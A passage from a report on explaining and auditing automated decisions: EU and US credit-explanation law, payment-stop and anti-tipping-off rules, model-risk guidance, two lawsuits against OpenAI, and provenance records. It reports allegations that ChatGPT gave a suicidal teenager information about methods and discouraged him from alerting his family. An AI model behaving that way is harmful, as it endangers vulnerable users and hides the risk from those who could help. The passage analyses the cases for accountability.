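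An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this fell short of the GDPR. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, then decided the agency had done enough, although the agency had provided nothing more. CK went to court again, and a court-appointed expert listed what she should get: her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that led to the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same calculation had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the answer.

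In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, but the court suggested that a counterfactual explanation might be. It also held that the agency had to explain any difference between the score it had used and the one it had shown her.

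This gives the customer an explanation they can read, but not necessarily a way to check whether it is true. The expert's list would have served an auditor better. The court's treatment of trade secrets partly addresses this problem. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer sees. Austria had a law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a law. The Amsterdam judges who later read X's unredacted notes did much the same.

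### One loan and four firms

Neither case had several stages that could each refuse the customer. Suppose a woman in Vienna applies to a bank for a €6,000 loan (the firms, scores and rules are invented). The bank runs three checks in this order and stops at the first failure:

1. A credit agency returns a score of 41. The bank refuses anyone below 50.
2. A fraud vendor returns a score, and the bank refuses at 0.70 or more. Hers would be 0.35.
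3. The bank requires six months in the applicant's current job. An AI provider's language model reads the start date from a payslip, and would find that she has been there for four months.

The bank refuses her at the first check. Because the bank refuses everyone who scores below 50, the agency's score appears to be a decision in its own right, and the agency owes her an explanation. The agency might tell her that her score would have been 53 without two missed payments. This is a correct counterfactual explanation of the score, but it is wrong as advice about the loan, because with a score of 53 she would have reached the third check and failed it.

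Only the bank can tell her that. Its own refusal is also automated and affects her significantly, so it owes her an explanation too. In my example, a complete explanation would have to mention the order of the checks and the rule about employment. But the CJEU did not have to decide whether a company must describe a stage that never ran, and a bank could plausibly argue that it didn't "actually apply" the third check to her data.

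If the second check had stopped her, the reasoning in the SCHUFA case might extend to the fraud vendor, although the court ruled only on creditworthiness. The GDPR's preamble names fraud monitoring as a purpose for which a law may authorise automated decisions, and it lists an explanation among the safeguards that should accompany them.

### Which reasons an American lender has to give

American law puts the duty on the lender, and has more detailed rules about which reasons to give. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to state the specific principal reasons, or to tell applicants that they have 60 days to ask for them. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal policy.

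The regulation's official commentary says that when a lender combines a score with a person's judgement, the reasons for a refusal must come from the part that the applicant failed. If the score is borderline and a loan officer then refuses the application, the reasons must come from both parts. If a single factor, such as a bankruptcy, leads to automatic refusal, the lender must disclose that factor.

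An American bank with the same three checks would therefore give the applicant reasons from the credit score and leave out her employment. Applying actual causation to the blocked payment gave a similar result. She might spend a year repairing her credit record before discovering the employment rule, although she would have satisfied it by then. A bank with the same rules that ran all its checks before deciding would presumably have to give the same applicant both reasons, because the commentary doesn't let a lender omit a principal reason.

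The lender also has to turn the score into reasons. The commentary accepts more than one method. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. With invented numbers and a pass mark of 50:

| Factor | Applicant | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
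|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 8 | 14 | 6 | 20 | 12 |
| Age of oldest account | 5 | 12 | 7 | 14 | 9 |
| Card balances | 10 | 13 | 3 | 21 | 11 |
| Income | 18 | 12 | none | 15 | none |
| Total | 41 | 51 | 10 | 70 | 29 |

A bank that reports two reasons would list the age of her oldest account and her missed payments under the first method, and her missed payments and card balances under the second. Both notices would be acceptable, but only the second mentions card balances, which may be the easiest of the three for her to change. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help. It doesn't require the lender to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "age of oldest account" is enough.

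A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, covers refusals based on a credit report, including refusals by insurers. The refusal notice must name the agency that supplied the report and state that the agency didn't make the decision and can't give the reasons for it. SCHUFA made essentially the same argument and lost. The American approach makes it clearer whom to ask, and it works if the lender can get reasons from the agency along with the score. The Act helps by requiring disclosure of the main factors that lowered a credit score.

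In 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued circulars warning lenders that the complexity of a model didn't excuse vague or inaccurate reasons. The Bureau has since withdrawn guidance on a large scale, starting with 67 documents in May 2025, so a lender shouldn't build its compliance on circulars. The duty itself is in the Act and the regulation. Bank supervisors have removed guidance as well. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded examination guidance on credit-scoring models that dated from 1997. (The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks in the United States.)

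### The AI Act's right to an explanation, and its exception for fraud

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from an organisation that used an AI system to make a decision about them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the decision has legal effects or affects the person to a similar degree, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

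This right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes assessing people's creditworthiness, with an exception for AI systems that detect financial fraud. It also includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not for car or home insurance.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 covers decisions based on a system's output, even if a person makes the final decision. A lender therefore couldn't avoid it by having an employee approve every refusal, a weakness that the Uber case exposed in the GDPR. But other laws can restrict the right, and it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide one, so an applicant whose refusal was fully automated would rely mainly on the GDPR.

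Because of the exception, the rights of the applicant in Vienna depend on which check stopped her. She could rely on Article 86 if it was the credit score, but probably not if it was the fraud score, although her loss would be the same and a suspicion of fraud is arguably the more serious accusation. One can reasonably argue for keeping details of fraud detection from fraudsters, but the exception depends on the system's purpose, so honest applicants lose the explanation too.

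The exception could also be hard to apply. Data about a person's device and address may help predict both fraud and default, and one model could use it for both. A bank that calls the result a "fraud score" but uses it to set credit limits would have a weak claim to the exception. An auditor would need to see how the bank used the score, because its name is weak evidence of its purpose.

### A stopped payment

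Two rules would have blocked the £4,000 payment by the bank assistant's customer. The American duty to give reasons wouldn't cover that decision, because the customer wasn't applying for credit. Article 86 wouldn't cover it either, even if the customer lived in the EU and the payment were €4,000, because payment screening isn't on the list of high-risk uses.

Under Article 79 of the EU's Payment Services Directive of 2015, a bank that refuses to carry out a payment order must notify the customer of the refusal. If possible, it must also give the reasons and explain how to correct any factual mistake behind them. These duties do not apply where another law prohibits the disclosure.

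Money-laundering law can forbid a bank to give its reasons. When a bank suspects that money comes from crime, it must report this to the national financial intelligence unit, which collects and analyses such reports. Article 39 of the EU's anti-money-laundering directive forbids the bank and its staff to tell the customer that they have sent or will send a report, or that an analysis is or may be under way. A directly applicable EU regulation with a similar ban takes over in July 2027. The United States and Britain also have bans, and in Britain tipping off a customer can be a crime.

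The same stopped payment can therefore lead to very different messages:

| Why the bank stopped the payment | Law on giving reasons | What the bank can tell the customer |
|---|---|---|
| A fraud score of 0.74 suggests that someone is deceiving the customer | Payment law. The GDPR too, if the decision is fully automated and affects the customer significantly | That the payment looks like a scam, and how to have a person review it |
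| The payment needs an overdraft, which the bank refuses because of a credit score | Payment law, the GDPR and, where the GDPR doesn't already provide the right, Article 86 | The main factors behind the score |
| The bank suspects money laundering and is preparing a report | Payment law, limited by the ban on alerting the customer | That it has not made the payment, and whom to contact |

One delayed payment might not affect a customer significantly enough for the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. Closing the account probably would.

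For cases in the third row, even a request for personal data may not help. Article 23 of the GDPR, which the CJEU quotes in the Austrian case, lets EU or national law restrict the right of access if the restriction is necessary and proportionate and respects the essence of people's rights. Such a law can also allow the restriction to be kept from people if telling them would defeat its purpose. A bank's only lawful answer may therefore be an email that neither confirms nor denies anything, even though this was a poor answer from X.

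A bank can also reveal that it has reported a payment by not explaining why the payment was stopped. If it explains every other stopped payment, customers will soon understand what a missing explanation means. The bank therefore needs a neutral message that it also uses for some harmless delays, so some innocent customers get less information than the law would allow. Even telling a customer that more than one check would stop the payment could break the law if one of those checks looks for money laundering.

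An AI assistant makes such a mistake more likely. If it can read the pipeline's log and a customer asks why a payment is late, the most accurate answer might be that an analyst has opened a money-laundering case. The bank should deny the assistant access to those entries rather than rely on another guardrail to catch the answer. Internal audit and the bank's supervisor still need the complete record, since they may be the only people able to notice that the check keeps stopping innocent customers.

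### What supervisors ask for in Canada and the United States

Laws that require reasons for a refusal protect individual customers. Supervisors check whether a bank or insurer understands and controls its models. Their checks affect what evidence will exist when a customer complains.

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) has issued a new version of its *Guideline E-23*, which takes effect on 1 May 2027. The current version covers only deposit-takers, according to Mondaq's *OSFI quarterly release*, and the new one adds insurers and other federally regulated institutions. The new version defines a model broadly enough to include AI and methods based on judgement. For each model with more than negligible risk, the institution should record the version, the date it went into use, its data sources, its dependencies on other models, its limitations and who approved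 it.

With that inventory and the time of a refusal, an auditor could look up which version of the credit model was in use. Under the guideline, institutions should also keep retired models and their documentation for a set period, which would make replay possible during that time. But the required information is about models rather than individual verdicts, so it doesn't include the score an applicant received or the order in which the bank ran its checks.

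OSFI expects institutions to set explainability requirements, which can vary with a model's purpose, autonomy and possible effect on customers. Institutions should pass explanations on to "the appropriate stakeholders". The guideline defines model stakeholders as the people involved in developing, using and governing the model, such as its owner and the legal team, so an institution could meet this expectation without explaining anything to a customer.

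OSFI leaves institutions to set their own criteria for when a model that keeps learning has changed materially. If small updates don't count, the model could give two applicants different verdicts while the inventory still lists it as the same version.

The American guidance of 17 April 2026 is narrower. It replaced the 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7, and the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* confirms that it doesn't cover generative or agentic AI. The new guidance also excludes fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticise a bank merely for not following it.

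For the bank assistant, the guidance would cover the fraud model and perhaps the injection classifier. It would leave out the assistant itself, the £2,500 approval rule, the exception for verified devices and probably the combination rule. A bank could validate both scores thoroughly without ever testing the logic that turns them into a verdict. Under the guidance, banks should also consider how models interact, but the mistakes in the earlier example came largely from the order of the rules and their exceptions.

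The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that general expectations about risk management and governance still apply to banks' use of generative AI, despite the exclusion. An American Banker opinion article, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complains that bankers have to work out the details themselves.

The OCC has since offered its examiners more help. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework on 4 November for evaluating banks' use of "super intelligence", the agency's new term for AI, following an executive order. The framework, which mainly covers generative and agentic systems, bases risk on the consequences of failure rather than technical sophistication. For example, a simple rule-based agent able to start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents (OCC, 2026). This approach suits guardrail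 pipelines better, because a crude rule can determine a pipeline's final verdict.

The OCC's supervisory framework includes sections on vendors, documentation and auditability, but it doesn't create binding requirements. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) also points out that using AI doesn't change a bank's legal obligations, even though AI's opacity can make an outcome harder to explain. An American bank that uses a language model to refuse credit must still give the applicant specific reasons.

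| | Canada's E-23 | US guidance, April 2026 | OCC framework, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Federally regulated banks, insurers and others | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Banks that the OCC examines |
| Generative AI | Within the broad definition of a model | Outside the scope | A main subject |
| Models from vendors | Covered, with their own risk ratings | Covered, even if the vendor withholds its code | Covered under vendor risk |
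| Status | Supervisory expectations from May 2027 | Not enforceable | Not enforceable |

Examiners can ask for more than the published documents require. Tolomia (2026) reports in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus of every routine* that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now ask lenders detailed questions about AI governance, vendors and ways to switch systems off. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and that their umbrella group has published questions and document requests that examiners may use.

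### Who can reconstruct the refusal

In the Vienna example, each firm holds a different part of the record:

| Firm | What it holds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | The application, the scores it received, its thresholds and the order of its checks | How the credit agency and the fraud vendor calculated their scores |
| Credit agency | The applicant's payment history, the weights and the score | Whether another check would also have led to a refusal |
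| Fraud vendor | The signals behind its score and the version of its model | What the bank did with the score |
| AI provider | The language model and, for a limited time, perhaps the payslip and the response | The employment rule that used the date |

The bank comes closest to explaining the refusal. If it kept everything it received, it can show which check refused her and repeat the comparison of her score, 41, with 50. It can't establish whether 41 was the right score. The agency can, but it doesn't know about the employment rule, so it can't tell her what would have got her the loan.

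The Federal Reserve acknowledges that vendors may withhold a model's code, data and methods, and advises banks to compare the model's outputs with what later happened. This works fairly well for loans the bank grants but badly for refusals, because the bank doesn't find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid or whether a stopped payment was fraudulent. To check its refusals, the bank would have to investigate a sample of stopped payments or obtain evidence from elsewhere.

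Contracts can close part of the gap. DWW's *OSFI New E-23 Model Risk Management Guidelines* counts at least five places where OSFI extends its expectations to models from outside suppliers, and Sookman, in *OSFI E-23 Guideline and Its Impact on Financial Institutions*, expects the guideline to further complicate already complicated contracts. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, contracts for technology services that support a bank's or insurer's critical functions must give the firm and its supervisors rights of access, inspection and audit, which are useful only if the supplier still has the evidence.

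The most useful contract terms for explaining individual refusals would be ordinary ones that require the vendor to supply each score with a request identifier, the model's version and the main factors behind the score. The vendor should also announce changes to its model and keep the old version for as long as a customer can complain.

An American applicant has 60 days to ask for reasons, and the lender generally has to keep records of a consumer's application for 25 months, but OpenAI ordinarily keeps API customers' text for no more than 30 days. If a language model misread the start date on a payslip, the lender would need its own copy of the payslip and of the model's response to prove the error. Without those copies, the file would show that an employment rule was correctly applied to the recorded date, but not that the date was wrong.

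When the firms don't cooperate, someone needs the power to compel them. A bank supervisor works mainly through the bank, but a data protection authority can go further. Article 58 of the GDPR lets it obtain all the personal data and other information it needs from companies that decide how to use the data and from those that process it for them. It could ask the agency for the weights, the vendor for its signals and the bank for the order of its checks, then tell the applicant as much as the law allows. But it would have to match the records of four firms, which could be impossible if they never used a common identifier for her application.

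## Warnings that led to no intervention: two OpenAI cases

The loan applicant in Vienna at least knew that the bank had refused her. The laws on credit, payments and content moderation require companies to explain actions they take, such as refusing a loan or hiding a post. When a guardrail raises a warning and the company does nothing, or does less than it could have, nobody gets a notice. The people who want an explanation may never have used the service. Two groups of lawsuits against OpenAI concern decisions of this kind.

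### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, at first for schoolwork. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025, in the first suit of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

The family's lawyers, Edelson PC, allege in their *First Amended Complaint* that OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image, and flagged 377 messages for self-harm. That total may include ChatGPT's own replies. By the lawyers' count, 181 of the flagged messages scored above 50% and 23 above 90%, and flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The lawyers also allege that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation, and that ChatGPT gave Adam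 information about methods and discouraged him from letting his family see the danger he was in.

The last image he sent, hours before his death, allegedly scored 0% for self-harm. A rule applied to each item separately would have passed that image at any threshold above zero. A rule that sent accounts to a human reviewer after ten flags in a week (an invented number) would have sent his by April, whatever the image scored. The lawyers allege that OpenAI could analyse whole conversations for such patterns and that this analysis "would have revealed" the warning signs, but they don't claim that OpenAI ran it.

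The timing of the scores also matters. The lawyers describe them as real-time records, but attribute the 0% score to OpenAI's Moderation API, which outside developers can run on text and images. If the lawyers ran it on the saved chats, the scores were produced afterwards, and OpenAI may have had different ones at the time, or none. If the scores come from OpenAI's logs, the warnings were in its systems while Adam was alive.

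A moderation score has no effect unless a rule ties an action to it. According to the complaint, OpenAI's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm content until May 2024, when the company told it to give users space to feel heard and not to leave the conversation. In February 2025, OpenAI allegedly removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care. These changes can be defended, since a flat refusal might leave a distressed person with nobody to talk to. But these instructions to the main model don't show what was supposed to happen when the moderation software returned a score of 90%.

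OpenAI responded in November 2025 that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also said he had told the chatbot that he had suicidal thoughts years before he began using it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objects that the family quoted selective portions of chats that needed more context.

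Both sides' counts could be correct, though neither explains why no person intervened. OpenAI acknowledged on the day of the lawsuit that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, so ChatGPT could have recommended help many times and still given dangerous answers.

In the table, "documented" means OpenAI has acknowledged the point or an official record shows it, and "alleged" means the point rests on the plaintiffs' filings.

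| Link in the chain | Documented | Alleged | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated flag | OpenAI has moderation software that scores content for self-harm | 377 flagged messages, 23 of them above 90% | Whether OpenAI had these scores at the time |
| Threshold | Nothing | Instructions to the model to continue the conversation | Which score, or how many flags, would have led to action |
| Human review | Nothing | OpenAI could send messages to a person | Whether anyone read the flagged messages |
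| Available actions | ChatGPT could suggest sources of help | OpenAI could have ended conversations, as it does for some copyright requests | Whether anyone considered doing so |
| Decision | Nothing | OpenAI chose not to use these measures for self-harm | Whether anyone made a decision about this account |

The last row is the most troubling for an auditor because there may have been no decision to explain. The software may have returned scores without anyone having decided what action they should trigger.

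At the time of Adam's death, ChatGPT could not alert a real person, according to experts cited in eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death*. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls, through which parents can receive safety notifications about their teenagers. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a similar feature for adults, who would choose a trusted contact.

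In February 2026, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was assigned (MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026)). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists Raine among them. The order decides how the courts will handle the cases and does not rule on the allegations.

### Tumbler Ridge: a ban without a call to the police

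On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the secondary school, and then herself. The B.C. government (2026) reports that another 27 people were wounded. Later that month, OpenAI confirmed that it had banned an account of hers in June 2025 after considering whether to tell the police (CP24, 2026). The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack (Vancouver Sun, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*).

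O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that an automated system detected the account and sent it to human review. The reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's policies and whether to refer the account to the police. OpenAI banned the account for a violation, but "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which it required for a referral.

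Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat against real people and recommended telling the RCMP, but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "absolutely false" that the head of that team had been involved. Kwon also denied that public relations played any part.

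The plaintiffs make this allegation "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something they believe but don't know first-hand. They attribute the decision to the head of global affairs or someone in his chain of command, but can't identify who made it.

The two descriptions of the review may conflict less than they seem to. The plaintiffs allege that reviewers found the threat credible, while OpenAI's threshold required it to be imminent as well. Reviewers could have been seriously worried and still concluded that the user's account did not meet the threshold. They could also have recommended a referral because they thought the threshold was too high.

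| Link in the chain | Documented | Alleged | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated flag | OpenAI's system detected the account | It flagged "gun violence activity and planning" | The score and the version of the software |
| Threshold | Referral required credible and imminent planning | Nothing further | How reviewers were told to judge "imminent" |
| Human review | Staff considered a referral | Investigators recommended one | Who took part and what reasons they recorded |
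| Available actions | A ban and a referral | Nothing further | Whether anyone considered a step between the two |
| Decision | OpenAI banned the account and did not tell the police | Managers outside the safety team overruled it | Who made the final decision |

OpenAI missed another warning after the ban. It had a system for detecting banned users who returned, but the company discovered the attacker's second account only after her name became public. It is not known whether the moderation software flagged conversations on that account. The ban had dealt with the policy violation but not the danger to other people.

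### What OpenAI and the authorities changed

According to O'Leary, OpenAI had begun revising its referral rules some months before the letter. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases, and a referral no longer depends on the user having discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of its automated thresholds. Altman apologised in April for not alerting the police (Michigan Public (2026)).

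O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if the company discovered it today. This counterfactual explanation suggests that the old rule prevented the referral. If the plaintiffs are right, though, the investigators recommended a referral despite the old rule, and it didn't happen because someone overruled them. OpenAI's statement doesn't show which explanation is correct because it describes only what would happen under a different rule.

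These are changes to a company's own policy. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, wants a national threshold for reporting by AI companies, and the B.C. government has pressed Ottawa for laws on online harms and AI. In September, Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, still criticised governments for letting companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats.

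### Why logs miss omissions

Software usually writes a log entry when it does something, such as refusing a message or closing an account. Continuing a conversation is the default, so it needs no command and may leave no entry. An auditor who finds nothing in the log can't tell which of these happened:

- The score was below the threshold.
- The score was high, but no rule attached an action to it.
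- An alert joined a queue and nobody opened it.
- A reviewer read the conversation and decided against acting.
- The check failed to run.

Each calls for a different remedy. The company might need to retrain the classifier in the first case, hire reviewers in the third and change its referral rule in the fourth.

Human decisions have the same problem. OpenAI could later say which month it banned the Tumbler Ridge account because the ban changed the account's status. The decision not to call the police changed nothing in the account system, and the reasons for it might survive only in messages or people's memories.

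OpenAI's defence in both cases relies on counting ChatGPT's actions. In the Raine case, it counts the times ChatGPT suggested that Adam Raine seek help. In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, it cites more than 1,800 refusals and more than 500 recommendations of professional help, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). These figures describe how ChatGPT behaved, but they can't show whether a person should have stepped in.

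### A record of the decision not to act

A useful record needs at least the score, the rule that set the threshold, the reviewer's reason and the options the reviewer rejected. For an account that a company bans without telling the police, it might look like this (all the entries are invented):

| Field | Entry | What it lets an auditor check |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Violence 0.93, classifier version 12, 14 flags in nine days | What the software returned at the time |
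| Rule | Refer if the threat is credible and imminent, version of 1 March, with the name of the person who approved it | Whether the reviewer followed the rule, and who answers for it |
| Reason | Threat credible, but no target or date | Which missing fact prevented a referral |
| Options rejected | Referral to the police, second review after 30 days | Whether anyone considered a smaller step |
| Decision | Ban, with two of five reviewers favouring referral | Who decided, and against whose advice |

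With these entries, an auditor could apply a new rule to the old facts and see whether the verdict changes. The record should also include any disagreement, because the final decision alone would look the same whether the reviewers were unanimous or a manager had overruled all of them. The Amsterdam court wanted proof that Uber's reviewers had done more than approve the software's flags, and a company that declines to act should be able to offer similar proof.

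The reviewer has to record the reason for a decision before anyone knows the outcome. Once someone has died, everyone involved has a motive to remember the decision differently, so an auditor would also need a way to detect later edits to that record.

ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, too many for anyone to write a reason for every message. Scores are easier to keep. If each user sent ten messages a week and each score took up 50 bytes (both invented figures), the scores would fill about 450 gigabytes a week, roughly the capacity of a laptop, so storing them would be cheap. A company could keep scores for all messages, also record the rule when an account crosses a threshold, and require written reasons only when a person reviews the account. It would also need people to read a sample from below the threshold, because a record triggered by high scores would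 have missed Adam's last image.

### People who never used the system

The students and teachers in Tumbler Ridge were not users whose requests a guardrail could refuse or whose accounts it could suspend. A right of access like the one Danny Mekić used against X covers a person's own data, so it would not normally give them the attacker's conversations or the reviewers' notes. OpenAI refused even the provincial government's request for the chat records, according to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*.

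The Raine family had more information because they found the conversations on Adam's devices. They could read what ChatGPT had written, but they couldn't tell from the chats whether an employee had seen a flag.

Lawsuits are the main way for the families in Tumbler Ridge to get the evidence. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that there were 41 by November 2026. OpenAI first argued that courts in British Columbia should hear them, then that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots. One plaintiff, whose wife was killed at the school, argues that some users treat ChatGPT like a therapist and relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

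The answer will affect explanations as well as damages. A company with a legal duty to warn would have good reason to record why it gave no warning, since it might have to defend that choice. Without such a duty, a detailed record would mostly give its opponents evidence.

On 3 December, a federal judge refused to let OpenAI keep the attacker's chats entirely sealed. According to Bot Mutiny, the judge allowed redactions for operational guidance on weapons and for the names of third parties, while the parties still had to negotiate over the complete logs. The Amsterdam appeal judges similarly required X to justify each deletion from its internal notes. The chats contain only what the attacker and ChatGPT wrote, so the families will need OpenAI's internal records or its employees' testimony to learn why nobody called the police.

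### Privacy, over-reporting and hindsight

A record of decisions not to act would mostly concern people who never harm anyone, and it could attach a stranger's judgement to some of their most private writing. Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people"* reports that in 2025 OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. A company can reduce the intrusion by restricting access and deleting low scores early, although deletion leaves auditors less to check.

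Referring more people to the police also has drawbacks. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by the plaintiffs' lawyers at Edelson PC, reports OpenAI's argument that frequent referrals could distress young people if officers arrive unannounced. Referrals can also be mistaken. In an invented example, reviewers examine 9,000 accounts flagged for violence, and ten of the users are planning an attack. If the reviewers refer nine of those ten and wrongly refer 5% of the rest, the police get about 459 referrals, of which 450 are mistaken. Planned attacks are so rare that even careful reviewers would probably refer many harmless people for each dangerous one.

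Written reasons could make this worse. A reviewer who knows that a lawyer may later read their reason for not referring someone, such as "no target or date", might refer everyone to be safe. Recording the reasons for referrals too, and checking a sample of both kinds of decision, would at least make excessive caution visible.

It is fair to object that both lawsuits rely on hindsight. After an attack, people read one conversation knowing how it ended, while the reviewer saw it among many others that led to no harm. The objection is weaker in the Raine case if the alleged flags are accurate, because they accumulated for months. Even then, one would need to know how many other users had a similar pattern and came to no harm.

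British Columbia contends in its lawsuit that one call to the RCMP "could have prevented the tragedy". OpenAI's records cannot establish that, because it depends on what the police would have found and could lawfully have done in June 2025.

An auditor can test the referral decision without relying on hindsight. The auditor would mix the June 2025 file with several hundred other accounts flagged in the same period, remove the names and outcomes, and give them to experienced reviewers who don't recognise the case. Half the reviewers would apply the old rule and half the new one. If most of those using the old rule refer the account, OpenAI's staff probably misapplied it or someone overruled them. If only those using the new rule refer it, the old rule is the more likely reason OpenAI didn't. Their results would also show how many other accounts in the sample OpenAI would have had to refer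 under the new rule to catch this one.

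## Proposals for a record that lets others reconstruct a verdict

A blind test of OpenAI's June 2025 decision would work only if the file still contained what the reviewers saw and an outsider could check that nobody had edited it since. Several proposals would make such checks possible. Most build on provenance, a record of which data, software versions, rules and people led to a result and how they were connected.

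### Following a decision across organisations

Scientists record provenance so that others can repeat their computations. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) proposes using the same methods to hold companies to account for automated decisions. It focuses mainly on chains of systems owned by different organisations, where people usually lose sight of data once it leaves their own system. A faulty sensor can then cause a bad decision several systems later, with no record connecting the two. Decision provenance would record what went into each decision, what it led to and which organisation was responsible for each step. An investigator could use this record to find the faulty step before examining any model in detail.

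Software can collect provenance in two ways. Developers can write logging into the application, which then records only what they thought to include. Or the platform that runs the application can record every data flow it observes, which misses less but produces very large records.

Singh and colleagues expect that most systems will need records from both the platform and the application. In the case of the bank assistant's blocked £4,000 payment, the platform could have recorded that the application never called the fraud model, but only the application could have recorded that this was because an earlier rule had already blocked the request. If a member of staff had reviewed the case, they would have had to write down their own reasoning.

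Singh and colleagues also point out that such records can have serious consequences for the company that keeps them. The company therefore has a reason to leave things out, although a complete record can clear it of blame.

### Explaining a loan from its record

In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published PROV, a common format for provenance. PROV has three basic kinds of item. An entity is a thing, such as an email or a score. An activity is something that happens over time, such as running a classifier. An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility. Named relations connect these items in a graph. In the bank's case, running the injection classifier was an activity that used the pasted email and generated the score of 0.86, and the bank was the responsible agent.

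Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Regulatory Requirements on Explanations for Automated Decisions with Provenance*, tested whether software could write explanations from such a graph. They built a simulated lender in three months, working with the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator. A model estimates the probability that a borrower will fail to repay. The lender rejects applications above 50%, approves those up to 20% and sends the rest to a loan officer, whose decision is also simulated.

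One applicant asked for $35,000 over five years to consolidate debts. The model estimated a 35.4% risk and recommended approval, but the officer rejected the application. The record contains the application, the credit history, the credit score, the values the software calculated from them, the recommendation, the officer's identifier and the review policy.

To write an explanation, the software extracts the relevant part of the graph and fills in a sentence template. If an applicant asks whether the decision was automated, the answer can name the officer who reviewed the recommendation and list the documents the officer used. The researchers worked with ICO staff to identify 13 kinds of explanation, and their prototype produced eight of them in real time. They left out three kinds about fairness and bias because people disagree about the definitions, and two others because they needed information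 from outside the software.

This shows that the method is feasible. The researchers didn't test whether applicants understood or accepted the explanations.

The record also contains no reason for the officer's disagreement with the model. An applicant who asked for one would get a list of documents. The timestamps are more informative, because they show that the whole assessment took 0.42 seconds. It was that fast only because it was simulated, but in a real case the same timing would be strong evidence that nobody had read the file. Huynh and colleagues leave open how to tell from a record whether a person's involvement was meaningful, which was the question that decided the Uber case.

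A provenance graph is better at ruling causes out than at identifying them. The applicant's job title is on the application but not among the values the model received, so the lender could truthfully say the model didn't use it. The graph can't show whether the values the model did receive affected the result.

### An audit trail for the life of a model

A verdict can depend on a change made weeks earlier, such as a new prompt. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* therefore proposes recording a model's history from its training data to incidents after launch. In one of its examples, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and the bank has to establish which version was running, which prompts and guardrails were active, who approved the release and whether anyone had made an emergency fix. This information is often scattered across a company's configuration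 files, software logs and emails.

The proposal collects it with emitters, small pieces of code that attach to existing tools and send an event to a shared log.

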